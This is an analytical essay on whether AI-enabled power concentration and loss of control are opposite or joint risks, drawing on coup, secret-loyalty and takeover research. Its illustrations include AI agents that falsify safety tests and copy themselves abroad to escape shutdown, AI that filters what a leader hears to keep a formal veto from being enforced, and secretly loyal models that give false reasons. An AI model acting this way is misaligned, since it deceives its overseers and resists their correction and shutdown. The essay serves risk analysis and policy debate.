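# AI-driven power concentration and loss of control: opposite risks or parts of one scenario?

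## The two risks and what it means to call them opposites

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change who holds power in two very different ways. It could let a few people rule over everyone else, because machines would do work for which rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Researchers call this *power concentration*. AI could also leave nobody in charge if people can no longer steer the systems they built, a failure researchers call *loss of control*.

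The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists power concentration and loss of control among its families of scenarios in which the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, and adds that these families are not mutually exclusive. Other writers see a tension between the two, because someone who wants to rule through AI needs AI that obeys, and AI that obeys has not escaped control. The disagreement is partly factual, but it also arises because people use the word "opposite" to make several different claims.

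### Power concentration

AI-driven power concentration means that a small group of people gains power over most others through AI, and the others can no longer check that power. For example, a president might replace the country's tax inspectors, police analysts and military staff with AI systems that work perfectly and take orders only from the presidential office. When a court orders the president to hold an election, the president refuses, and the officials and soldiers who might once have forced the president to comply by walking out no longer have their jobs.

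Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. They divide the extreme form of the risk into three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes too entrenched for anyone to meaningfully contest or reverse. Their account of entrenchment explains why AI might matter more than earlier tools of rule. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could desert them, and ordinary people, who had some leverage because economies and armies ran on their labour. AI that does the work of both groups weakens these restraints.

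None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not prove that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, so anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper also allows for cases in which the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend, as it does for the imagined president.

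### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that the people responsible for them cannot reliably direct, correct or stop. Suppose a *developer*, an organisation that trains advanced AI models, assigns AI agents to build its next model and run the safety tests on it. Training has left the agents with a strong tendency to get good test results by any means. They falsify the records, and when the engineers start to investigate, the agents copy themselves to rented servers abroad. The engineers shut down their own data centre, but the copies keep running, and neither the company's chief executive nor anyone else can stop them.

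Published definitions of loss of control differ over whose control is at stake. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the term when a human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted outcomes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

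Loss of control also varies in severity. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, uses a scale that starts with mere deviations. Next is "bounded" loss of control, which can do great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. The most serious level is "strict" loss of control, which is both severe and hard to end. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale. A report of "loss of control" can therefore refer to an incident that lasted an afternoon or to the end of human government, which causes a good deal of confusion.

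People can also lose control of AI without any rebellion. Bengio and colleagues call the loss of control *active* when AI systems undermine oversight, as the escaped agents do. They call it *passive* when people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence fades, for example when a cabinet approves whatever its AI advisers recommend because no minister can follow the reasoning any more.

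The usual suspected cause of active loss of control is *misalignment*, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment and loss of control are distinct, however. A system that robustly pursues its developer's aims will remain controllable, as Uuk and colleagues explain, but developers might also keep a misaligned system under control with sufficient safety measures.

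### Who loses power, and to whom

Power concentration means that most people lose power to a few people, while loss of control means that people lose power to AI systems or lose it without anyone gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that disruption by AI can make people lose control even if no AI system gains any. The extreme form of each risk is a takeover. In a *human takeover*, a person or small group uses AI to seize decisive power. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems that pursue their own goals gain decisive power over people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this as loss of control to the AI systems themselves.

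In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales defines three terms that help distinguish a takeover by AI from one by a human. "Domination" is illegitimate power over people, "incapacitation" is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives, and "disenfranchisement" is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. A human dictator can dominate and incapacitate people. But as long as the dictator shapes events, humanity as a species is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even though nearly every individual has lost their influence.

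Some writers deliberately use "power concentration" to cover both risks. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes concentration of power as a concern "whether in the hands of a few entities or the AI itself". On that usage, an AI takeover is one kind of power concentration, and it makes little sense to ask whether the two risks are opposites. But one reason to keep the terms separate is that AI systems that displaced humanity might not form a small group. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* uses the term "power shift" for the case where many actors still hold power but none of them is human.

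The hardest cases to classify involve a *secret loyalty*, which is a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that supplies AI advisers to a government council that has consolidated American AI development. For years, the advisers subtly further Apex's interests. Apex's executives can steer them, but the council cannot. Chin and colleagues handle such cases by treating control as always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. On the stricter test, where control is lost only if nobody controls the systems, the Apex story is a case of power concentration alone.

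### What a small group might come to hold

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean different things. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. Development is concentrated if a few organisations produce the leading models. Services are concentrated if a few firms host those models and sell access to them, and so have most of the customers. Control is concentrated if a few people decide what the AI systems do. If three developers served a billion customers, each of whom set AI whatever tasks they liked, development would be highly concentrated but control would not. All three kinds of concentration depend on *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and a handful of companies already hold most of that capacity.

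A commenter on Barnett's post objected that these dimensions form a chain of dependency, because whoever owns the hardware and the models can cut everyone else off, and would probably do so once AI became powerful enough. Barnett replied that a cloud company such as Amazon could in principle seize the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money and has to honour its contracts. This argument is weaker if a developer could earn more by keeping its best AI for itself, or if a government took over the data centres. Barnett concedes that governments may have held the real control all along.

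Concentrated services can do harm even if nobody abuses them. When thousands of organisations depend on one AI system, a single fault can make many of them fail at once, which is called a *correlated failure*. This is one way market structure is relevant to loss of control.

Political power is a further step. A company that serves most of the world's AI customers can raise prices and drive out rivals, but it cannot levy taxes or command an army, and a legislature can still break it up. 80,000 Hours notes that having very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions", and the people who run those institutions now will fight to keep them. The article describes three ways a group could gain political power. It could seize an institution, for instance by using military AI that obeys one official. It could grow so rich that governments depend on the taxes it pays and stop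 needing their voters. Or it could distort what people know, so that they never organise against it. Success in one of these ways makes the others easier, but even a group that captured one government would not yet decide everything important, since no government does so today. Market shares are therefore evidence about the early stages of power concentration, but rather weak evidence about whether any group would complete it.

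### Leads, races and the intelligence explosion

A large enough advantage in AI might let power become concentrated faster. A *decisive lead* is an advantage so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Stead and Hobbs give the example of military and intelligence AI that neutralises other countries' deterrents and defences.

The most common explanation of how a lead could grow so large is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that rapid progress feeds on itself. Pistillo and colleagues cite a definition under which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. A developer that started this process slightly ahead of its rivals might finish it far ahead. But 80,000 Hours treats it as a real possibility that the feedback would be weak, or that it would end quickly and let rivals catch up.

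The prospect of such a lead encourages a *race*, in which each developer or state gains by being first and so has reason to spend less on safety. Once AI does most of the research, the steps that people still perform slow it down, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back on automation then puts a company at a growing disadvantage. A race affects both risks because the winner might gain enormous power and every competitor has a motive to remove the human checks that keep AI systems under control.

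### Three meanings of "opposite"

In the strictest sense, calling the two risks opposites means that they cannot both happen at once. If a ruler's power consists of command over AI systems, then those systems must be obeying, so the ruler has not lost control of them. A single coherent counterexample would refute this claim, and whether one exists depends largely on whether control comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment does. They describe a possible worst of both worlds, in which an AI system follows its operator's wishes well enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still pursues aims that make an AI takeover likely.

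A weaker claim is that each risk makes the other less likely. Say, purely for illustration, that power concentration (C) and loss of control (L) each have a probability of 20 percent. If they were unrelated, both would happen with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The weaker claim requires only that the true figure be lower:

P(C and L) < P(C) × P(L)

Even if the chance of losing control fell to 1 percent once power had concentrated, both disasters could still happen. If learning that power has concentrated should lower one's estimate of loss of control, then learning that control has been lost should lower one's estimate of concentration by the same proportion. This holds even though one risk may affect the other more than the reverse. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer without competitors would feel less pressure to skimp on safety, and that would-be rulers may hesitate to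 use AI that could turn on them. But it adds that the struggle to become the sole developer could push everyone to take more risks, and it leaves the net effect open.

Finally, people may mean that measures against one risk worsen the other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes an axis that runs from control to distribution. Some dangers are reasons to restrict the most capable models to governments or trusted parties, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely and make what laboratories and governments do with them more transparent. This meaning concerns the available tools and is independent of the other two. Risks that exclude each other can still share a remedy. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, audits of a model's objectives make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with them. Two risks could also occur together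 even if every known remedy for one made the other worse.

### Three meanings of "together"

A *joint scenario* is one course of events in which both power concentration and loss of control occur. In the simplest kind, one follows the other. For example, a junta uses obedient AI to seize a country, and ten years later the successors of those AI systems stop obeying. The country suffers both, but never at the same time, so the scenario is compatible with the exclusion claim.

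Both risks can also occur at the same time at different levels of society. A company's executives might hold unchecked power over a nation's economy through the AI services they sell, while the company's engineers can no longer correct the models that run its research. If several bodies share command of the AI systems, one may keep control while another loses it.

Or one risk may cause the other. A ruler who dismisses every independent auditor removes the people who would have noticed that the AI was misaligned. Conversely, after a frightening incident with runaway AI, a parliament might grant a small council emergency powers over all data centres, and the council might never give them back. This differs from a common cause, such as a race, which could bring about both risks without either contributing to the other.

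### Four possible outcomes

The table sorts whole courses of events, so a story in which the two risks follow one another counts as "both".

| | People keep control of AI | People lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Power stays distributed** | *Neither.* Many developers sell reliable AI, and courts, voters and competitors still restrain them. | *Loss of control only.* Runaway agents disrupt banks and hospitals in dozens of countries, and no group of people comes out on top. |
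| **A few people gain unchecked power** | *Power concentration only.* A president governs through obedient AI and cancels elections. | *Both.* A junta takes power with AI, hands it the army and the police, and later finds that it ignores their orders. |

If the exclusion claim is right, the events in the bottom-right cell can only happen one after the other. If the two risks merely make each other less likely, they can also happen at the same time, though less often than if they were independent.

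## Arguments that one risk excludes or reduces the other

Four arguments suggest that power concentration and loss of control are opposite risks. They are most persuasive for takeovers. The argument from obedience supports the claim that the two cannot happen at once, while the other three support at most the weaker claim that one makes the other less likely.

### Ruling through AI requires AI that obeys

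1. A person can rule through AI only if the AI carries out that person's orders.
2. If AI carries out a person's orders, that person has not lost control of it.
3. Therefore, a human takeover that relies on AI cannot coincide with loss of control.

Detailed accounts of human takeover start from obedient AI. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, describes leaders who replace their soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and heads of AI projects who build secretly loyal systems. When Davidson discussed the report on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, remarked that the technology behind some of these coups "is just alignment", which is what safety researchers are trying to achieve.

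In one of Davidson's examples, an American president takes power with military robots. During tension with China, the United States rushes AI into its armed forces, and the president insists that the robots must simply obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. Critics warn that this would permit a coup, but the president overrules them. The president can then ignore the courts, because the robots will clear away any protest. This takes obedient robots but not a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is so obvious.

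The reply is that a coup requires less obedience than the argument suggests. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few of them want to fight their own side, so most go along with whoever seems to have won. A minority can therefore defeat a majority whose members don't know how many others also oppose the coup. Davidson thinks plotters could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

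In that case the plotters need one system in ten to obey them, perhaps for a few days. The other nine might have aims that nobody understands. Even the systems that obey might become less reliable once their task changes from seizing a capital to running a country for decades. The argument therefore holds only for systems carrying out the ruler's orders, and only while they do so.

### A sole developer can afford to be careful

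1. Competition pushes AI developers to skimp on safety.
2. A sole developer has no competitors.
3. Therefore, a sole developer would skimp less, and AI takeover would become less likely.

80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously and says power concentration might reduce two other dangers. Great powers could not go to war if one country held all the power, and a bioweapons catastrophe would be much less likely if only one actor had access to the dangerous capabilities.

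Its main reply is that the struggle to become the sole developer could itself be dangerous, because powerful people who expect to lose everything will take bigger gambles and act more aggressively towards their rivals. A defender of the Forethought report made a similar point in the LessWrong comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing the report. The commenter argued that the possibility of human takeover gives everyone more reason to race, because the winner would gain personal dominance and the losers would be completely dominated.

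Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that continued competition among several developers carries a 20 percent risk of AI takeover, while a sole developer, once established, would run a risk of only 2 percent. If the contest to become the sole developer carries a risk of 15 percent, the total is:

1 − (0.85 × 0.98) = 0.167

The total risk is then about 17 percent, a modest improvement. But if the contest carries a risk of 19 percent, the total rises to almost 21 percent, and continued competition would have been slightly safer. The two paths are equally risky when the contest risk is about 18 percent. Even a very safe monopoly therefore does little to reduce the total risk if most of the danger comes before it is established.

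A sole domestic developer might still have a foreign rival. In the 80,000 Hours story about Apex AI, the United States merges its AI projects because it fears China. The merger removes the domestic rivals but not China, and warnings that China will overtake the country later help defeat a proposal to stop Apex from buying even more computing power. Formal models of races also treat the number of remaining competitors as only one of several factors that affect safety.

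80,000 Hours also denies that people must choose between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. Regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods could reduce the pressure on developers without giving one of them all the power. The argument still has some force. The defender of the Forethought report guessed that a single centralised project would make human takeover more likely but reduce the risk from misalignment. That guess seems most plausible if governments agree to merge their projects early, before any of them expects to win.

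### Would-be rulers will not use AI they distrust

1. People who want power for themselves will not entrust a takeover to AI that they expect to turn on them.
2. If AI is misaligned, they will expect it to turn on them.
3. Therefore, nobody will attempt a takeover with misaligned AI.

80,000 Hours lists this deterrent among the reasons power might stay distributed. Worries about misalignment could also slow the spread of AI through the economy, which would leave AI's owners with less wealth and influence. In the AXRP interview, Davidson agrees that a president who knew AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army.

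The argument's weak point is its assumption that would-be rulers will recognise misaligned AI. They will act on their beliefs about the AI, but the result also depends on whether it is actually aligned.

| | The would-be ruler trusts the AI | The would-be ruler distrusts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is aligned with the ruler** | The ruler attempts a takeover and keeps power if it succeeds. | The ruler makes no attempt, although it might have worked. |
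| **The AI is misaligned** | The ruler attempts a takeover and prepares the way for an AI takeover. | The ruler makes no attempt. |

In Davidson's example of the bottom-left case, a president trains military AI to be loyal, wrongly believes that the training has worked, and stages a coup. The coup can succeed even though nobody has solved alignment, and misaligned AI may eventually replace the president. Davidson points out that most people who worry about misalignment have in mind AI that seems aligned but isn't. The deterrent works best when the AI's faults are obvious, and such AI is probably not the most dangerous kind.

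Deterrence also has to work on everyone who could attempt a takeover. If ten officials have the means and nine of them distrust the AI, the tenth can still go ahead. The person who acts will tend to be the one who trusts the AI most, perhaps too much. Fear of a rival may also outweigh distrust. An official who sees a 30 percent chance that the AI will turn on its user might keep a comfortable position rather than take that risk, but might take it to avoid living under a rival's rule.

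Davidson concedes that if everyone knew alignment was unsolved, solving it would make coups more likely by removing a reason not to attempt one. But if would-be rulers already mistakenly trust their AI, solving alignment does little to encourage them and mainly changes who holds power after the coup.

### A human takeover pre-empts an AI takeover

1. Most of the risk of AI takeover comes from races between developers or states.
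2. A human takeover ends the race.
3. Therefore, a human takeover prevents AI takeovers that would otherwise have happened.

The LessWrong post on *AI-enabled coups* said that work against coups would be valuable even if human takeover were only one tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. A commenter replied that this reasoning failed because, if human takeover is that much less bad and also pre-empts AI takeover, it might be "the best thing that could happen to humanity", and the case for preventing coups looks particularly weak.

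A follow-up comment made the claim more precise. If "one tenth as bad" means that human takeover destroys 10 percent of the value of the future, while AI takeover destroys nearly all of it, then anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10 percent likely should welcome a slightly higher chance of human takeover. According to a footnote, this holds only if human takeover reduces the probability of AI takeover and the probability of no takeover equally.

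Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research and a co-author of the Forethought report, rejected that condition. Finnveden agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race inside the country would be over. The coup would also suggest that alignment was working, since AI capable of taking over a country would have done so on someone's orders and then handed over the power. But if alignment was working, an AI takeover was unlikely even without the coup. Finnveden therefore expected human takeovers mostly to replace futures with no takeover at all, especially since a coup attempt would give misaligned AI an easy chance to seize power for itself.

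To illustrate the disagreement, suppose AI takeover has a harm of 1 and a probability of 20 percent, while human takeover has a harm of 0.1 and a negligible initial probability. Each percentage point of AI takeover then counts as one point of harm, and each percentage point of human takeover counts as 0.1 points. If human takeover becomes one percentage point more likely, other outcomes must become one percentage point less likely in total. The resulting reduction in harm depends on how much of that decrease is in the probability of AI takeover.

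| Share of added human takeovers that replace AI takeovers | Harm added | Harm avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 less harm |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 more harm |

If the added percentage point comes proportionally from all other outcomes, a fifth of it comes from AI takeover, and the commenters are right that harm falls. If only 5 percent of it comes from AI takeover, harm rises. With *h* for the harm of human takeover and *s* for the share that replaces AI takeovers, the change per added percentage point is:

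change in harm = *h* − *s*

This formula doesn't include the probability of AI takeover. That probability matters only for estimating *s*, and it gives a good estimate only if human takeovers are equally common in futures that were heading for AI takeover and in other futures. Someone who thought AI takeover was 50 percent likely would still have reason to oppose coups if *s* were 5 percent.

A simple model shows how Finnveden's point could make *s* so small. Suppose that alignment fails in 25 of every 100 futures and that AI takes over in 20 of those 25. If human takeovers are equally common whether alignment works or fails, one in four of them happens where alignment has failed, and *s* is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent. But AI that isn't aligned with a would-be ruler has little reason to hand over power. If only one in sixteen successful human takeovers happens where alignment has failed, *s*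 drops to 5 percent.

In this second case, AI takeover seldom follows human takeover, but usually not because human takeover prevented it. Similarly, few people who run a marathon die within the next year, mainly because people in poor health don't enter. Finnveden's reasoning therefore supports the claim that the two takeovers rarely occur together but undermines the idea that one protects people from the other.

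Another participant in the discussion doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower after a coup. The international race would continue, and misaligned AI that had taken over the United States through a human leader might keep using that leader while it gathered more power. The participant also argued that a coup would suggest a higher risk of misalignment. Almost nobody wants power grabs, and known measures such as audits of AI systems and better information security could make them harder, so a world that had failed to take those steps would probably have neglected basic alignment work too.

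Finnveden answered that AI would have to be very capable before it could enable a coup, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards. Leaders willing to overthrow their own government would probably be willing to end the race too. Finnveden accepted that this argument fails if the race is very tight.

The possibility of a later AI takeover changes the calculation substantially. In the favourable case, where one in five added human takeovers replaces an AI takeover, the entire benefit would disappear if more than about one in nine of the new rulers eventually lost everything to AI. The participants were unsure whether to call it a human or an AI takeover when AI systems are bound to win eventually and keep a human leader in place only because it is convenient. Finnveden noted that the label makes no practical difference, because the future is lost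 to AI either way and the harm is 1 rather than 0.1.

### Whether human takeover would be less bad

The commenters took the figure of one tenth from a sentence where it was assumed for the sake of argument. Davidson doubts that human takeover would be any less bad than AI takeover. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives Davidson's reasons and tentatively concludes that AI takeover would be less bad.

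Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and they still benefit from selfish acts that nobody notices. Developers reward their models for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can monitor a model's behaviour, and even its thoughts, much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson judged the AI models of the time to be nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

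The kind of person or AI system that would actually seize power matters more than the average one. An AI takeover would suggest that alignment methods had failed, and the values of future AI are so uncertain that the AI that took over might have very bad ones. Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover look worse, but argues that the effect is moderate. Whether AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it is disposed to cooperate, respect the law and accept correction. Training might fail to instil that disposition and still give the AI fairly good goals.

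Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually high in the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of AI. But people often behave badly to gain or keep power, and a ruler with complete security and immense wealth would have less reason to. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence, because a human ruler might make enormous mistakes in handling threats or dangerous technologies, though one who took good advice from AI could avoid them.

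Davidson concedes that the case depends on a kind of training that may not last. Future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for finishing quickly and avoiding anything unnecessary. AI systems with such drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people. Davidson still expects some training in kindness and honesty to influence the models, and suggests training coding AIs in simulated companies, where they would have to deal with colleagues and customers.

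Davidson first posted the essay on LessWrong in January 2025 as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and readers there disputed this part of the case. One of them, evhub, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, and expected it to be hard because more training would reward only results. Davidson asked whether this affects how bad an AI takeover would be or only how likely it is. The reply was that it affects both, because the difficulty of alignment determines the values of the AI that takes over. Another reader suspected that AI models seem kinder than people partly because they have never faced the same incentives, and that AI agents would start to behave like people if they had similar opportunities.

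Davidson had also argued that AI would care about things people can recognise, because people and AI systems divide the world into similar concepts. One critic replied that neural networks often learn goals different from the ones their trainers intended. In a well-known type of example, a network meant to identify tumours learns to identify rulers instead, presumably because rulers appeared in the tumour pictures. Someone else objected that this shows only that AI may pursue the wrong goal, not that people couldn't understand the goal, since a ruler is a familiar object. The critic accepted the point and said the expectation that more complex systems would have stranger goals was an intuition without strong evidence.

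The critic's other objection was that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. A defender of Davidson's view answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. The defender argued that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler might have killed over 95 percent of humanity if he could easily have replaced them with AI. The critic thought that even tyrants mostly want something from other people, such as love or fear, and that extinction is permanent, whereas the situation of any survivors could still improve.

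That last point is important, but AI might weaken it. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and lists reasons why a regime that ruled through AI could last far longer. People would have lost their leverage as workers and soldiers. AI systems could preserve a dictator's values indefinitely after the dictator died. A global regime would have no foreign enemies. Survivors' chance of freedom might then be almost entirely theoretical. 80,000 Hours allows that a secure ruler might let people live in great comfort, but it doesn't find the more hopeful arguments particularly compelling.

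In the AXRP interview, several months after the essay, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as perhaps the second most important risk from AI, behind AI takeover. This is consistent with the essay, because a risk can be more important overall by being more likely. Davidson added that extra work on coups might be worth more than extra work on AI takeover, since fewer people work on coups.

The dispute matters for the pre-emption argument because the worse human takeover is, the larger the share of added human takeovers that must replace AI takeovers to avoid a net increase in harm. If human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover, at least half must do so. If it is equally bad, all of them must, and if it is worse, no share is enough. The argument therefore works only if human rulers would be much better than the AI they pre-empt, and if enough of them take power in futures where AI would otherwise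 have taken over. Alignment has failed in most of those futures, which makes them the futures where a would-be ruler is least likely to have AI that hands over the power.

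## Arguments that rulers could lose control of the AI they rule through

Someone who rules through AI needs it to obey, but that doesn't guarantee it will. Several writers argue that the people who gain the most power from AI would be badly placed to keep control of it. Some attribute this to how a ruler takes power. Others think that anyone who depends on sufficiently advanced AI will eventually lose control of it, even if they acquired it lawfully.

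### Coup leaders have few people to watch the AI

A company that worries about misaligned AI can pay people to watch it. Engineers can read samples of the AI's work, auditors can test it, and security staff can cut off its access to servers. This works because those people broadly accept what the company is trying to do. Most people would oppose a coup, however, so Finnveden argues that a coup leader can't easily use people to control the AI systems while those systems are seizing power, and has to trust the systems instead.

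Imagine a general who plans to seize the capital with military AI. The general could ask 200 engineers to search the systems' logs for signs of disobedience, but the same logs would reveal the plot. If each engineer independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting a judge or a journalist, the chance that at least one of them would do so is:

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

If the general relies on five trusted friends instead, the risk of exposure falls from 87 percent to about 5 percent. But five people can't check much of what the AI is doing, so the general has to choose between keeping the plot secret and overseeing the AI.

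A misaligned system would benefit from the lack of supervision, and also from the weapons and network access the plotters gave it, which it would otherwise have to obtain by itself. They would also tell it to deceive outsiders, so behaviour that would alarm an ordinary operator would look to the plotters like the system doing its job.

The argument is weaker for a popular leader, or one with a large and disciplined party, who could find enough loyal people to monitor the AI. Plotters could also rely on earlier safety work by engineers who didn't know how the AI would be used. That work helps little if the plotters have since retrained the AI to serve them, because nobody outside the plot has tested the altered version. A ruler who survives the first few months might rebuild some supervision of the AI, since engineers would have less reason to think that speaking out could change anything.

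The LessWrong essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other...* credits Finnveden with the idea that measures against hidden loyalties in AI could also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Fewer plotters would hand power to systems that might betray them. But the essay warns that many plotters might accept a 90 percent risk of AI takeover for a 10 percent chance of commanding a loyal *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than any person).

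### A leader whom AI systems keep in place

Finnveden considered a case in which a human leader believes that a coup succeeded, but the AI systems are bound to win eventually and keep the leader in place for convenience. The leader is useful to them in international politics. Finnveden left open whether this is a human takeover or an AI takeover.

Who is in control depends on whether one looks at the orders the AI carries out or the ones it would refuse. Day to day, the leader gives commands, the AI obeys them, and the citizens live under a dictatorship. But if the leader ordered the systems to shut down, they would not comply. Unless the leader gives that order, nobody can easily tell this arrangement from a real human takeover.

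*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises a theory by the economists Aghion and Tirole in which formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. In these terms, a leader who rules through AI has formal authority, but the AI has real authority.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains why AI with almost any goal might prefer such an arrangement. As long as people can override an AI system, they might stop it from reaching its goal. The system can reduce that risk without hurting anyone, for example by controlling what the leader hears. In the extreme case, the leader keeps a formal veto but could never enforce it. Even AI that cared about people's welfare would have this incentive. However, the argument depends on the AI regarding its goal as settled and seeing no value in people's corrections. If developers succeeded in training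 AI to welcome correction, it would no longer have the incentive.

If power concentration and loss of control keep their usual meanings, the case involves both at once. The citizens can no longer check the leader's power, and the leader can't correct or stop the AI. This is a problem for the argument from obedience, which assumes that a person controls any AI that carries out their orders. A defender could reply that the leader holds power only as long as the AI allows it, so the AI took over on the day of the coup. That reply preserves the claim that the two takeovers exclude each other, but it also means that seeing who gives the orders isn't enough to identify a human takeover.

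The leader might still be able to regain control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dependence on AI permanently disempowers people only if they have no realistic way to restore their influence. A leader who could assemble enough officials and technicians to run the country without AI would still have a way, but the coup was designed to make those people unnecessary.

### Secret loyalties

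The leader in Finnveden's case is wrong about whom the AI serves. When an AI has a secret loyalty, everyone is wrong about this except the person or group it serves, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls its *principal*. The principal might be a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. Even the developer may not know about the loyalty, as *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out.

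For example, a developer's head of research might tamper with the training of a model that a defence ministry will use to choose suppliers. The model then favours firms in which the head of research owns shares, and gives false reasons for its recommendations. The ministry's auditors and the developer's safety team would call it misaligned, because it secretly pursues something other than its stated purpose. Only the head of research, who wanted it to favour those firms, would say it works as intended.

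AI could also become loyal to someone by accident. The LessWrong essay on intentional loyalties gives the example of a poorly designed reward that makes a model loyal to the company's chief executive. An honest executive would report the fault and have engineers correct it, but a less honest one might keep quiet and use the model's loyalty to take power.

A secret loyalty does not guarantee that the principal controls the AI. To insert one, a plotter has to solve a version of the alignment problem. Plotters and defenders can therefore both lose, according to the essay, as in Davidson's example of the president whose military AI only seemed loyal.

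Even an AI that is successfully made loyal to a ruler may be hard for that ruler to control, because serving a person's interests is different from obeying their instructions. The AI has to decide what the ruler's interests are, and whether it is loyal to the ruler as they were when they trained it or as they are 20 years later. If it thinks the ruler is making a mistake, it might ignore an order for the ruler's own good, and the ruler would have no reliable way to stop it.

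### Misaligned coalitions

If auditors struggle to tell a secretly loyal system from a misaligned one, perhaps the difference matters less than people think. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping the usual distinction between misuse, in which people use AI to do bad things, and misalignment, in which AI decides to do them on its own. Ngo suggests thinking instead about a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Either the humans or the AI systems might lead it, and possibly nobody knows which.

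Ngo's main reason is that AI is changing from a tool into an agent. Someone who misuses an agent gives it an instruction and leaves it to act by itself. From then on, it may behave much as it would if the plan had been its own. Ngo, whose talk drew on research at OpenAI, also argues that many safety problems come in similar pairs:

| If the worry is misaligned AI | If the worry is misuse |
|---|---|
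| Developers need to monitor what AI systems do. | Developers need to monitor what users do with them. |
| AI might behave well for a time and then switch to a different plan. | Someone might have planted a "backdoor", an input that makes AI switch its behaviour. |
| One AI might send another a hidden message that makes it do something harmful. | A person might write a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets AI to ignore its rules. |
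| Rogue AI might take over. | A few people might concentrate power. |

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) also puts less weight on whether AI goes rogue. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the raw power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever directs it.

The proposal works well for some remedies. Software can block an unauthorised order to launch drones whether a colonel or an AI system issued it. But the essay on intentional loyalties lists several remedies that depend on a person being involved. People who tamper with a model have to get past access controls and code reviews, where they may leave traces, whereas a goal that emerges by accident doesn't have to get past either. The threat of prison can deter a person but has no effect on a training process. Auditors can also draw up a fairly short list of people to whom a model might be loyal and test it for each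 one, but they have no comparable list of the strange goals that AI might develop by accident.

Whether a human or the AI leads a coalition matters even more once the coalition has begun to act. Arresting a president might end the coup if the AI obeys the president, but if the AI is in charge, the arrest removes a figurehead and might prompt the AI to stop pretending to obey. Better alignment would prevent an AI-led takeover but might give human plotters an AI they can depend on more.

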